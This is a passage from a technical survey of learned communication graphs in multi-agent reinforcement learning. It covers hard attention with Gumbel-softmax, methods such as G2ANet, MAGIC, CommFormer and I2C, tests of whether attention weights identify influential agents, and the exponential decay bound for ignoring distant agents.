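| Both, same default for every link | 54.2% | 1.72 |
| Both, defaults that differ by group (HIBCG) | 81.4% | 2.74 |

The effect of the link penalty depended heavily on its default. With the same default for every link, adding this penalty to the message penalty lowered the StarCraft win rate from 75.5% to 54.2%, and the method did worse in the battle than QMIX with no graph. With defaults that differed by group, the method did best on both tasks. On a StarCraft map with 25 identical units, which have no roles to distinguish, the two kinds of default performed about equally, at 97.2% and 96.5%.

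## How can a learned graph leave agents out entirely?

Hard attention gives some peers a weight of exactly zero, which avoids the dilution that soft attention can cause in a large team. However, it is difficult to train a network to choose which peers to exclude.

### Why keep-or-drop choices block gradients

A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how much the final error would change if one of the network's numbers changed slightly. Suppose a network scores each peer between 0 and 1 and keeps those above 0.5. If a peer's score rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the peer is still dropped and the error stays the same, so the gradient is zero. Keeping the peer might reduce the error a lot, but the gradient doesn't reflect that. Making the choice at random, with the score as the probability, doesn't help, because a random draw has no gradient either.

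One way round this is to treat the choice as another action and learn it by trial and reward. REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for this, makes a choice more likely if a high reward follows it. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, used it to train IC3Net, in which each agent has a gate. The gate $g_j$ is 1 if agent $j$ broadcasts its memory $h_j$ at that time step and 0 if it stays silent. Agent $i$ then receives

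$$c_i=\frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j\neq i} g_j h_j$$

where $J$ is the number of agents present and $C$ is a learned matrix. A silent agent is silent towards everyone, so IC3Net leaves out senders, not individual links.

In a game where predators competed to reach a prey, they learned to stop broadcasting once they reached it. When the predators gained from each other's success, they broadcast almost all the time. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises the communication gate as a black box, because it learns only from rewards and has no explicit measure of how uncertain the agents are or how much their beliefs differ.

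REINFORCE also gives noisy gradients. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of these gradients grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the choice. The variance is manageable with one gate per agent, but much higher with a separate choice for every pair of agents.

### The Gumbel-softmax trick

Jang and colleagues separate the randomness from the network's output. Suppose a network gives a link a probability of 0.6 of being kept and 0.4 of being dropped. For each option, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, turns it into noise $g=-\ln(-\ln u)$, and adds the noise to the logarithm of the option's probability. Picking the option with the larger sum gives "keep" exactly 60% of the time. But picking the larger sum is still a hard choice, so the method replaces it with softmax:

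$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ln\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result is to a hard choice. One draw might go like this:

| | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability $\pi$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $\ln\pi$ | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Random number $u$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Noise $g$ | −0.19 | 1.03 |
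| Sum | −0.70 | 0.11 |
| $y$ at $\tau=1$ | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| $y$ at $\tau=0.1$ | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

"Drop" wins this draw. If the probability of keeping the link rises to 0.65 and the noise stays the same, "drop" still wins, but the value of $y$ for "keep" at $\tau=1$ rises from 0.31 to 0.35. This slightly changes the final error, which gives the network a gradient to learn from.

Lowering the temperature brings the values closer to 0 or 1 but makes the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and reduce it during training. They also describe a "straight-through" version, which uses the hard choice to compute the output and the soft values to compute the gradient. This version can drop a peer completely, but its gradient is only approximate. In four tests on images of handwritten digits, the soft version beat all five older gradient estimators, including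 REINFORCE, while the straight-through version did so in only one.

### G2ANet: first cut, then weigh

Liu and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax in G2ANet, the two-stage attention behind GA-Comm and GA-AC. G2ANet starts from a complete graph and encodes each agent's observation as a vector $h_i$. For agent $i$, an LSTM (a recurrent network) reads the pair $(h_i,h_j)$ for each peer $j$ in turn. A further layer and Gumbel-softmax turn each output into $z_{ij}$, which is 1 if agent $i$ keeps agent $j$ and 0 if it drops it. Soft attention then uses queries and keys to weight the peers.

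An ordinary LSTM reads the list of agents in one direction, so its choice about the first peer could not depend on the others, though it often should. If two teammates are watching the same junction, for example, an agent may need to hear from only one. Liu and colleagues therefore use a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the list forwards and backwards. It still reads the agents in sequence, and because a team has no natural order, numbering the same agents differently could change which ones it drops. The attention in DGN and DICG gives the same result in any order.

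Reading peers one after another is also slow. *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) compared GA-Comm with its own method, MAGIC, which has no recurrent network in its selection step. GA-Comm took twice as long as MAGIC to train with 3 agents, three times as long with 5 and four times as long with 10.

GA-Comm feeds the weighted sum $x_i$ of the peers' vectors into the policy, $a_i=\pi(h_i,x_i)$, which is trained with REINFORCE. GA-AC's critic works like MAAC's, except that it cuts links before weighting the peers.

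### A dropped agent that still takes a share

The printed formula for the soft weights has a flaw. With $s_{ij}$ as the score from the query and key, it amounts to

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij}s_{ij})}{\sum_m\exp(z_{im}s_{im})},\qquad x_i=\sum_{j\neq i}z_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,h_j$$

If agent $i$ drops agent $j$, then $z_{ij}=0$ and agent $j$ adds nothing to $x_i$. But agent $j$'s score also becomes 0, and since $\exp(0)=1$, it still adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The usual fix is to mask dropped agents before normalising by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials 0.

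Suppose an agent keeps two peers, with scores of 2 and 1, and drops the rest:

| Peers dropped | Weights as printed | Sum | Weights with masking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 97 | 0.07 and 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 |

The printed formula keeps out irrelevant information, since the dropped peers' vectors never enter the sum. But the more peers an agent drops, the less the remaining ones contribute. Training can compensate by raising the remaining peers' scores, as it can with ordinary dilution, but this is harder if the number of dropped peers keeps changing.

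The formula for GA-AC has the same problem and is also inconsistent. It sets the product $z_{ij}\alpha_{ij}$, which is 0 for a dropped agent, proportional to an exponential, which is never 0. The code that produced the results may differ from the printed formula.

### Did dropping agents help in Traffic Junction?

Liu and colleagues tested GA-Comm on Traffic Junction, the task also used for TarMAC and DICG. Cars follow fixed routes through one or more junctions and can only accelerate or brake. In this version, a car sees only its own position, so it has to rely on messages. A collision carries a 10-point penalty, and a small delay penalty grows with the time a car has been on the road.

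Niu and colleagues later ran the same methods themselves. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over 10 runs in the first study and 5 in the second, with up to 5, 10 or 20 cars:

| Method | Liu: 5 | 10 | 20 | Niu: 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 93.5 | 78.8 | 6.5 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 66.7 |
| IC3Net | 93.2 | 90.8 | 70.9 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GA-Comm | 99.7 | 97.6 | 82.3 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
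| MAGIC | – | – | – | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |

Liu and colleagues found that GA-Comm's lead over IC3Net grew from 6.5 points with 5 cars to 11.4 with 20, which they take as evidence that cutting links helps more in larger teams. However, CommNet and IC3Net both average the messages they receive, so the lead may come from GA-Comm's soft attention, and Liu and colleagues report no version with soft attention alone. Singh and colleagues fixed IC3Net's gate open in this task, because communication is almost always useful in cooperative tasks and training the gate takes time. If Liu and colleagues kept that setting, their IC3Net cars also received messages from all the other cars.

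The second study makes it doubtful that dropping cars matters here. To speed up training, Niu and colleagues let all the cars communicate in every method. GA-Comm then reached 95.8% with 20 cars, up from its original 82.3%, and MAGIC reached 98.0% with its selection step switched off. The two studies differ in other ways. For example, Liu and colleagues describe success per time step, while Niu and colleagues count episodes without a collision. Still, cars can evidently do very well in this task without ignoring other cars.

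Liu and colleagues' other test is fairer because it compares GA-AC with MAAC, which uses soft attention but does not cut links. Five predators chased two faster prey and earned 10 points per capture. After 1,500 episodes, GA-AC had a higher average reward than MAAC and MADDPG, but it learned more slowly than MAAC at first, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its more complex network. Because each predator had only four peers, the test gives little evidence of how well cutting links works in a large team.

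### MAGIC: a new graph at every step

MAGIC builds its graph with a component called the Scheduler. A graph attention network first encodes each agent's message in the context of the others. A small network then takes each pair of encodings and uses Gumbel-softmax to output $g_{ij}=1$ if agent $j$ should send to agent $i$ and 0 if not. The links can be one-way, and if the agents exchange several rounds of messages per time step, each round can have its own graph.

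The weights on the remaining links come from

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{g_{ij}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k g_{ik}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

Because $g_{ij}$ multiplies the exponential, a dropped agent gets none of the total weight, which avoids the flaw in G2ANet's formula. The weights also vary smoothly with $g_{ij}$, so the error in the agents' actions can train the Scheduler directly. Unlike MAGNet, MAGIC therefore needs no separate loss for its graph.

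Selection did help in a football simulation where three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper and earned a reward only for scoring. MAGIC's attackers scored in 98.2% of episodes with the Scheduler and 91.0% without it, compared with 88.8% for GA-Comm and 70.0% for IC3Net. Each attacker could see the whole state, so even agents with full information can benefit from ignoring some messages. As in GA-AC, selection may have slowed early learning.

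MAGIC's training puts no penalty on links and no limit on their number, so an agent drops a peer only if that improves the reward. Niu and colleagues measured how many links remained when three predators searched for a prey. They divided the number of steps saved by communicating by the density of the graph, meaning the share of possible links in use:

| Method | Density | Steps saved | Steps saved ÷ density |
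|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.644 | 7.56 | 11.7 |
| GA-Comm | 0.514 | 5.87 | 11.4 |
| IC3Net | 0.638 | 6.42 | 10.1 |
| CommNet | 0.667 | 6.46 | 9.7 |

By this measure, "Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming" concludes that MAGIC communicates 27.4% more efficiently than the average competitor. But its lead over GA-Comm is only 3%, and its graph is barely sparser than CommNet's, in which every predator hears every other. MAGIC scores high here mainly because it makes better use of messages. A designer who must strictly limit communication would have to add a cap or a penalty.

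Another practical drawback of the Scheduler is that it needs every agent's message before it can decide who should talk to whom. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) raises this problem for methods in which a central component, or proxy, builds the graph, because all the agents must have perfect communication with the proxy while they act. IC3Net's gate, by contrast, uses only the agent's own memory.

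### CommFormer: one graph for the whole task

CommFormer, the method in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem by choosing the graph before the agents start to act. It learns one matrix $A$ with a score for every pair of agents, and the designer sets the share $S$ of links to keep. Each agent gets $k=S\times N$ links, where $N$ is the team size. With 10 agents and $S=0.4$, each agent gets four links.

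During training, CommFormer adds Gumbel noise to each row of scores and keeps the $k$ highest, so it sometimes tries links that don't yet rank at the top. It alternates between updating the network that chooses the actions, with the scores fixed, and updating the scores, using different games. After training, CommFormer stops adding noise, and each agent permanently keeps its $k$ highest-scoring links. Attention then weighs the messages at every time step, with attention scores of minus infinity for missing links.

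Hu and colleagues tested CommFormer with $S=0.4$ on 14 StarCraft II tasks and compared it with a version that keeps every link. The two had the same win rate on ten tasks, including one with 25 marines. The table shows the other four tasks and includes results for MAPPO, which uses no communication. The last column shows a later, gated version from *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

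| StarCraft task | MAPPO | CommFormer, 40% of links | CommFormer, all links | 40% of links, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 88.2% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.1% | 96.9% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.4% | 96.9% | 100% | 83.3% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 78.1% |

Dropping 60% of the links lowered the win rate little or not at all on most tasks, but by 12.5 points on the last one. It never beat the full graph, so leaving agents out reduced communication here but didn't improve play. CommFormer's lead over MAPPO doesn't come only from its graph, because its agents also choose their actions one at a time, as in the multi-agent transformer.

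The choice of links matters. When Hu and colleagues tried ten fixed random graphs per task, the win rates varied widely, while the learned graph did consistently well. In an easy task, one link per agent was enough for a 100% win rate, but harder tasks and larger teams needed a larger share of the possible links. If that share stays constant, the number of links per agent grows with the team. At $S=0.4$, an agent in a team of 100 has 40 links, and keeping it to five would take $S=0.05$.

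A permanent graph suits agents that communicate by wire. Hu and colleagues point out that if the graph changes from step to step, every pair of agents still needs a channel in case they need to use it. But the links in a permanent graph belong to particular agents, so if two robots swap places, each still listens to its old partners. A team with more agents would also need a new matrix.

The gated version partly solves this by letting each agent decide, from its own observation, whether to receive messages over its permanent links at that moment. Gating reduces the number of messages, but it lowered the win rate by 9 to 14 points on the last two tasks in the table. In a game where only some of the agents can see the prey, it raised the time to capture from 7.6 steps to 15.7.

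### The number of pairs

The main objection to choosing links from all pairs of agents is that a method must score every pair. A team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ directed links, so 10 agents have 90 and 100 agents have 9,900. GA-Comm and MAGIC recompute these scores at every time step. CommFormer learns them once, but its memory use still becomes a concern in large teams. Soft attention over the whole team also scores every pair, so cutting links adds computation on top of that scoring.

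Learning which links to include is also difficult. Each link can be present or absent, so there are $2^{N(N-1)}$ possible graphs for $N$ agents, as Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCoUT*. For 10 agents, that is about $10^{27}$. Scoring each link separately avoids searching through all these graphs, but when a team of 100 agents does well, the training signal still has to be divided among 9,900 decisions about links.

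### Choosing only among nearby agents

One reply is to let a fixed rule pick the candidates and a learned one choose among them. Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, do this in a method called GAMFQ. An agent sees others within 6 cells and considers at most the 20 nearest. Much as in MAGIC, graph attention and Gumbel-softmax then mark each one as kept or dropped. The agent's Q-function takes in the average action of those it keeps:

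$$\tilde a_i=\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}g_{ij}\,a_j$$

where $M_i$ is the number of neighbours kept. With 20 candidates each, 100 agents need at most 2,000 scores instead of 9,900, and 1,000 agents need 20,000 instead of 999,000.

Selecting which agents to include also recovers some of the information that a plain average hides. In the earlier example with four teammates and two enemies, if an agent keeps only the two teammates next to its target, the average is entirely attack in one case and entirely retreat in the other.

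Yang, Liu and Zhou tested GAMFQ in three MAgent games against ordinary mean-field Q-learning, the mean-field actor-critic and a mean-field method for agents with limited vision. They gave the two ordinary mean-field methods the same field of view. In a battle of 25 against 25, GAMFQ won more than 70% of its games against each of them. With 40 predators against 20 prey, its win rate reached 100%.

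Yang, Liu and Zhou also report mixed results on Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In a game where agents could fight or gather food, GAMFQ won more games than the limited-vision method but had a lower rating in both pairings. The win rates are better evidence because the team with more survivors wins, whereas the ratings are based on each team's total reward, which includes food. Both measures come from only two trained teams per method.

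It is less clear how GAMFQ learns which agents to keep. The printed algorithm stores each average action in memory and later trains the Q-function on that stored average, which can't carry a gradient back to the network that selected the agents. The program would have to recompute the average during training, but the printed steps don't include this.

The tests also stop at about 50 or 60 agents. Yang, Liu and Zhou argue that the share of the team an agent can see matters more than the team's size, but they did not test larger teams. Selecting locally also has a drawback, because sparse graphs can delay access to important information from further away, as Wittner (2026) notes in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

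### Choosing through groups

SCoUT, by Vora and colleagues, keeps every agent as a candidate but simplifies the choice. Every few time steps during training, it uses Gumbel-softmax to sort the agents into a few groups. Sorting 100 agents into 10 groups takes 1,000 scores, while scoring every ordered pair of agents would take 9,900. An agent can belong partly to several groups, and the affinity between two agents is the sum, over all groups, of the products of their shares. With two groups, agents with shares of $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.8,0.2)$ have an affinity of $0.72+0.02=0.74$. If the second agent's shares were $(0.1,0.9)$, the affinity would be 0.18.

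At each time step, an agent decides whether to send a message and, if so, picks a single recipient, so a team of 100 sends at most 100 messages per step. During training, the affinities make agents in similar groups more likely to be chosen without ruling out any agent.

SCoUT judges whether a message was worth sending by comparing the critic's estimates with and without it in the recipient's combined messages. COMA and MAAC isolate an agent's contribution to the reward in a similar way, but SCoUT does this for single messages, so the training signal for each choice no longer depends on everything else the team did.

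After training, SCoUT discards the groups and the critic, and each agent chooses a recipient using only its own memory and the messages it has received. This avoids the central scheduler that MAGIC needs. Each agent still compares all possible recipients, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the team's size. Vora and colleagues report that SCoUT nevertheless remained effective with hundreds of agents, while earlier learned communication methods got worse as teams grew.

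## Do the learned weights find the agents that matter?

A method that learns its own weights or links can still pick the wrong peers. Checking whether it has done so requires a definition of "matter". A peer may matter because it has a high attention weight, because it changes what another agent does, or because it changes the reward. Often, but not always, all three are true of the same peer.

### Three meanings of relevance

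Suppose a delivery robot receives messages from three cameras and takes a detour if their weighted average is above 0.5. Cameras A and B watch the same corridor and both send 1, for "blocked". Camera C watches a different corridor and sends 0. The attention weights are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. If a camera falls silent, the remaining weights scale up to sum to 1:

| Silent cameras | Weighted average | Robot's choice | Outcome |
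|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Detour | Arrives |
| A | 0.60 | Detour | Arrives |
| B | 0.71 | Detour | Arrives |
| A and B | 0 | Straight on | Gets stuck |

Camera A has the largest weight, but silencing it alone changes neither the robot's action nor its reward, because camera B carries the same information. Silencing both lowers the reward.

An agent can also matter in one of the other two senses but not the other. A message might make the robot pass a pillar on the left instead of the right, which changes its behaviour but not its reward if both ways take equally long. A worker who decides whether the parcel gets unloaded affects the reward, but the robot can ignore that worker if its best route is the same either way.

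### What a picture of the weights can show

To show that MAAC finds the right peers, Iqbal and Sha plot one rover's weights over the four towers, with its pairing held fixed. The plot is informative because the right answer is known to be the paired tower. A critic that settled on a tower at random would be right one time in four, but equal weights did poorly in this task, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. However, the plot covers only one rover, and it shows the weights the critic used in training, not what the rover used when it moved.

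Other pictures are harder to check. Liu and colleagues illustrate G2ANet with groups of cars at a junction, but cars at the same junction are close together, so a simple distance rule could produce similar groups. In Malysheva and colleagues' example from MAGNet, a shared graph links each teammate to a different opponent, but this can't show whether the players would have done worse with the links swapped.

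A hand-picked example suggests something to test, but it shows only that a pattern occurred once, not how often it occurs, whether another training run would produce it, or whether the agents' actions depend on it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that seem to influence an agent playing Atari games. Researchers' explanations based on these maps were often subjective and impossible to refute. Atrey and colleagues tested such explanations by asking what the agent would do if the game were different, and concluded that the maps are more useful for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

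### Do attention weights explain a network's output?

Language researchers have argued at length over whether attention weights show which inputs matter. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

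Neither was consistently true. When they deleted each word in turn and ranked the words by how much the output changed, the ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking by attention weight. On film reviews, Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged about 0.3. They also constructed very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same.

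Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the word-deletion result but objected to the constructed attention weights. They argued that these weights reveal little about a network because it learns its own weights together with its other parts, while the constructed ones are inserted afterwards. They instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. The networks did so, but their weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's did.

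They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that reads every word separately. When detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the imitator's and 0.40 with equal weights. So the original weights did contain information about which words mattered, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test, replacing the learned weights with equal ones, applies directly to agents. In three of their six tasks, this lowered the score by less than 0.01, and they argue that attention can't explain a prediction that can be made without it. By this standard, MAAC's weights in Cooperative Navigation would explain little, because equal weights did almost as well there.

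Deletion suits teams even better than text, because a peer can actually stop communicating, while a sentence with a missing word may be ungrammatical. Constructed weights are less useful because when peers carry the same information, many weightings give the same output, and a tiny change in one action can grow over an episode.

The text experiments also suggest that attention weights are more trustworthy when each input is encoded separately. Jain and Wallace's main network mixes information between words before it applies attention. When they encoded each word separately, the weights' agreement with a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews. MAAC encodes each agent separately, but in DGN's second layer and TarMAC's second round of messages, a peer's vector already contains information from other agents. A high weight on that peer may therefore reflect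 the importance of another agent.

### Removing links from trained teams

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tested attention weights in teams of three to five simulated robots. In one task, each robot knew only its own position, speed and goal, so it needed messages to avoid the others. If the weights mark the influential links, keeping only those links should change a policy's output little, and removing them should change it a lot.

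They scored attention by the difference between these two changes and compared it with two methods that search for the influential links after training. GNNExplainer, which gives every link a strength, tended to score best, followed by attention and then GraphMask, which keeps or drops each link entirely.

Kailas and colleagues then added a penalty on the entropy of the weights to the training loss:

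$$H(\alpha)=-\sum_j \alpha_j\ln\alpha_j$$

Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59, so penalizing entropy pushes each agent to concentrate on a few peers. With this penalty, attention beat GNNExplainer, usually with little loss of performance. But the penalty changes the policy as well as the explanation, so this result doesn't show that weights from methods trained without it are reliable. The test also removed peers only partially, because each link kept a strength of one minus its weight. A peer with a weight of 0.2, for example, kept a strength of 0.8. The test also measured changes in the policy's output, which may not affect the reward.

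### Individually inferred communication

Another approach is to measure influence directly and use it to choose the peers. Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, do this in a method called I2C. It uses a central critic to compare how agent $i$ should act if it takes agent $j$'s action into account and if it doesn't:

$$I_i^j=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a_i\mid a_{-i},o)\,\|\,P(a_i\mid a_{-ij},o)\big)$$

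Here $o$ contains all agents' observations, $a_{-i}$ the actions of all agents except $i$, and $a_{-ij}$ the actions of all except $i$ and $j$. The first distribution is a softmax over the critic's values. The second comes from taking a softmax over the joint actions of $i$ and $j$, then summing over $j$'s actions.

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow bridge. For robot 1, the critic's values are:

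| | Robot 2 crosses | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 crosses | 0 | 3 |
| Robot 1 waits | 2 | 1 |

Robot 1 crosses with probability 0.12 if it takes into account that robot 2 is crossing, and 0.68 if it ignores robot 2's action. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.67, so robot 2 matters to robot 1.

I2C labels a pair as worth connecting if the divergence exceeds a threshold, and trains a small network to predict the label from agent $i$'s observation and agent $j$'s identity. After training, an agent can therefore choose whom to ask without the critic. The agents it asks reply with their encoded observations. The divergence concerns a peer's action, but the reply describes what the peer sees, so I2C adds a training term that helps agents infer the action from the observation.

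They tested I2C with seven agents covering seven landmarks, where each agent could see and contact its three nearest peers:

| Whom agents contact | Landmarks occupied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Peers chosen by I2C | 6.13 | −0.73 |
| All visible peers | 4.69 | −1.08 |
| Random visible peers, about as often as I2C | 4.79 | −1.30 |
| Nobody (MADDPG) | 4.25 | −1.26 |

The random version is the most useful comparison because it has nearly the same amount of communication, so I2C's advantage over it must come from whom the agents contact and when. I2C's agents contacted more than 80% of visible peers early in an episode, when they had to settle who would go where, and about 10% at the end. With seven predators chasing three prey, I2C's gain over contacting all visible peers was smaller (−0.83 against −0.88).

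Ding and colleagues also used the measure to decide when TarMAC's cars should communicate at all. With up to 20 cars, this reduced communication by about 37% and raised the success rate from 89.2% to 92.2%. Here the measure covers all of a car's incoming messages together, so the result is not evidence about choosing between peers.

### Links that change the joint payoff

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, measure influence on estimated reward. Their method, CASEC, writes the team's Q-function as a sum of individual terms and pairwise payoffs $q_{ij}$, as in a coordination graph. It scores each link by how much the payoff varies with the peer's action:

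$$\zeta_{ij}=\max_{a_i}\operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big]$$

Suppose attacking is worth 5 if a teammate also attacks and −2 if the teammate retreats, while retreating is worth 0 either way. The variance is 12.25 for attacking and 0 for retreating, so the link scores 12.25. If attacking were worth 5 whatever the teammate did, the link would score 0. CASEC keeps a fixed share of the links, choosing those with the highest scores, and finds the best joint action by passing messages along them. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that dropping a link leaves the two agents' actions unchanged, and the bound rises as the score falls.

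This measure can disagree with I2C's. If a teammate's action adds 10 to agent $i$'s payoff whatever agent $i$ does, CASEC's score is 25 but I2C's is 0, because agent $i$'s best action stays the same. The link may still matter for the teammate's own choice.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing links on six tasks, with eight training runs each. The table shows final scores, where higher is better:

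| Task | Payoff variance | Random links | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha: 10 islands send messages without colliding | 49.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Pursuit: 10 predators catch prey in pairs | 4.83 | 4.72 | 4.75 |
| Hallway: groups among 12 agents arrive together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Sensor: 15 sensors scan targets jointly | 25.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Gather: 5 agents meet at the best goal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
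| Disperse: 12 agents staff four hospitals | 8.57 | 7.71 | 9.45 |

Attention did worse than random links in four tasks. This is evidence against attention as a way to find which agents must coordinate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of links, because the attention version also uses its weights to scale the payoffs and lacks a loss term that the other two share. Attention did best in Disperse, perhaps because each agent there observes only its local hospital's needs and benefits from what others see.

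In Sensor, Wang and colleagues also removed links from trained teams and measured the return. CASEC's return fell as it lost links, but the return of DCG, an earlier method trained with every link in the coordination graph, didn't change.

### Re-weighting neighbours by intervention

The average action $\bar a_i$ in mean-field learning can hide the neighbour that matters. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an agent's policy would change if the average were replaced by the action of one neighbour, $a_k$:

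$$T_{ik}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s,\bar a_i)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid s,a_k)\big),\qquad w_{ik}=\frac{T_{ik}+\varepsilon}{\sum_m (T_{im}+\varepsilon)}$$

The agent then acts on the weighted average $\sum_k w_{ik}a_k$. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the weights more equal. If three neighbours go left with $T=0.05$ each, one goes right with $T=0.60$, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the neighbour going right gets a weight of 0.77, which moves the average from 25% right under equal weights to 77% right.

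In MAgent battles with 64 agents per side, this method beat ordinary mean-field Q-learning and a version that weights neighbours by attention. Random weights did worse than the plain average, so unequal weights alone don't explain the gain. The team trained with 64 agents also won nearly all its battles with 100 agents per side when the opponents were mean-field agents trained at that size, and 32% of its battles with 400 per side.

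However, the formula uses only each neighbour's action, so two neighbours who did the same thing always get the same weight. In the earlier example with four teammates and two enemies, the method still can't account for whether the attackers are next to the agent's own target.

This also casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' interpretation of the weights. They attribute high weights on the front line to the fighting there, low weights near its edge to those agents' safer position, and high weights at the very edge to a chance to outflank the enemy. But position can affect the weights only through the actions that agents take there.

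### A test that would settle a case

The missing experiment is to silence one peer and compare the change in return with that peer's weight. For agents that exchange messages while acting, one would freeze the trained policies and run many episodes twice from the same starting points, once normally and once with agent $i$ cut off from agent $j$:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid i\text{ does not hear }j]$$

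If the weights reflect which agents matter, peers with high average weights should have a large positive $\Delta_{ij}$. A negative value would mean agent $i$ does better without peer $j$. Ranking peers by weight should also predict $\Delta_{ij}$ better than ranking them by distance, across several training runs.

A policy trained without missing messages can perform badly just because a message is missing, so a second version of the test would replace agent $j$'s message with one from another episode. Removing peers in pairs would detect cases like the two cameras. For a large team, the test would have to use a sample of the links.

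MAAC's agents act without attention, so testing whether a peer matters would require hiding that peer from the critic throughout training and comparing the resulting policies. Each peer or group tested would need a new set of training runs.

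## How much is lost by ignoring distant agents?

Silencing peers measures the loss only after training, one pair or group at a time. If the agents sit on a fixed network and directly affect only their neighbours, a proof can bound the loss before training. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, proved that an agent's Q-function depends less on other agents the further away they are. They used this result to build a learning method that ignores agents beyond a chosen number of hops.

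### The exponential decay property

In their model, each agent $i$ has its own state $s_i$ and action $a_i$. Its next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its direct neighbours $\mathcal N_i$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\big(s_i'\mid s_i,s_{\mathcal N_i},a_i\big)$$

Agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ depends only on its own state and action and lies between 0 and some maximum $\bar r$. The team maximises the discounted average of all the agents' rewards, and each agent chooses its action based only on its own state. Syed and Bai's building, with a temperature controller in each room, fits this model.

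Since the team's reward is an average, its Q-function splits exactly into one term per agent:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,a)$$

A sum like this is called a factored value function. Guestrin and colleagues also use one in their coordination graphs, but they assume that each term involves only a few agents. Here each $Q_i$ can depend on the whole team, as in Syed and Bai's chain, so treating it as local is an approximation.

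To measure the error, write $z_{\text{near}}$ for the states and actions of agent $i$ and everyone within $k$ hops of it, and $z_{\text{far}}$ for those of everyone else. The exponential decay property holds with constants $c>0$ and $0<\rho<1$ if, for every policy, every agent and every $k$,

$$\big|Q_i(z_{\text{near}},z_{\text{far}})-Q_i(z_{\text{near}},z_{\text{far}}')\big|\le c\,\rho^{k+1}$$

In words, changing everything beyond $k$ hops changes agent $i$'s expected future reward by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$.

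A truncated Q-function leaves out the distant agents by averaging over what they might be doing:

$$\hat Q_i(z_{\text{near}})=\sum_{z_{\text{far}}}w(z_{\text{far}};z_{\text{near}})\,Q_i(z_{\text{near}},z_{\text{far}})$$

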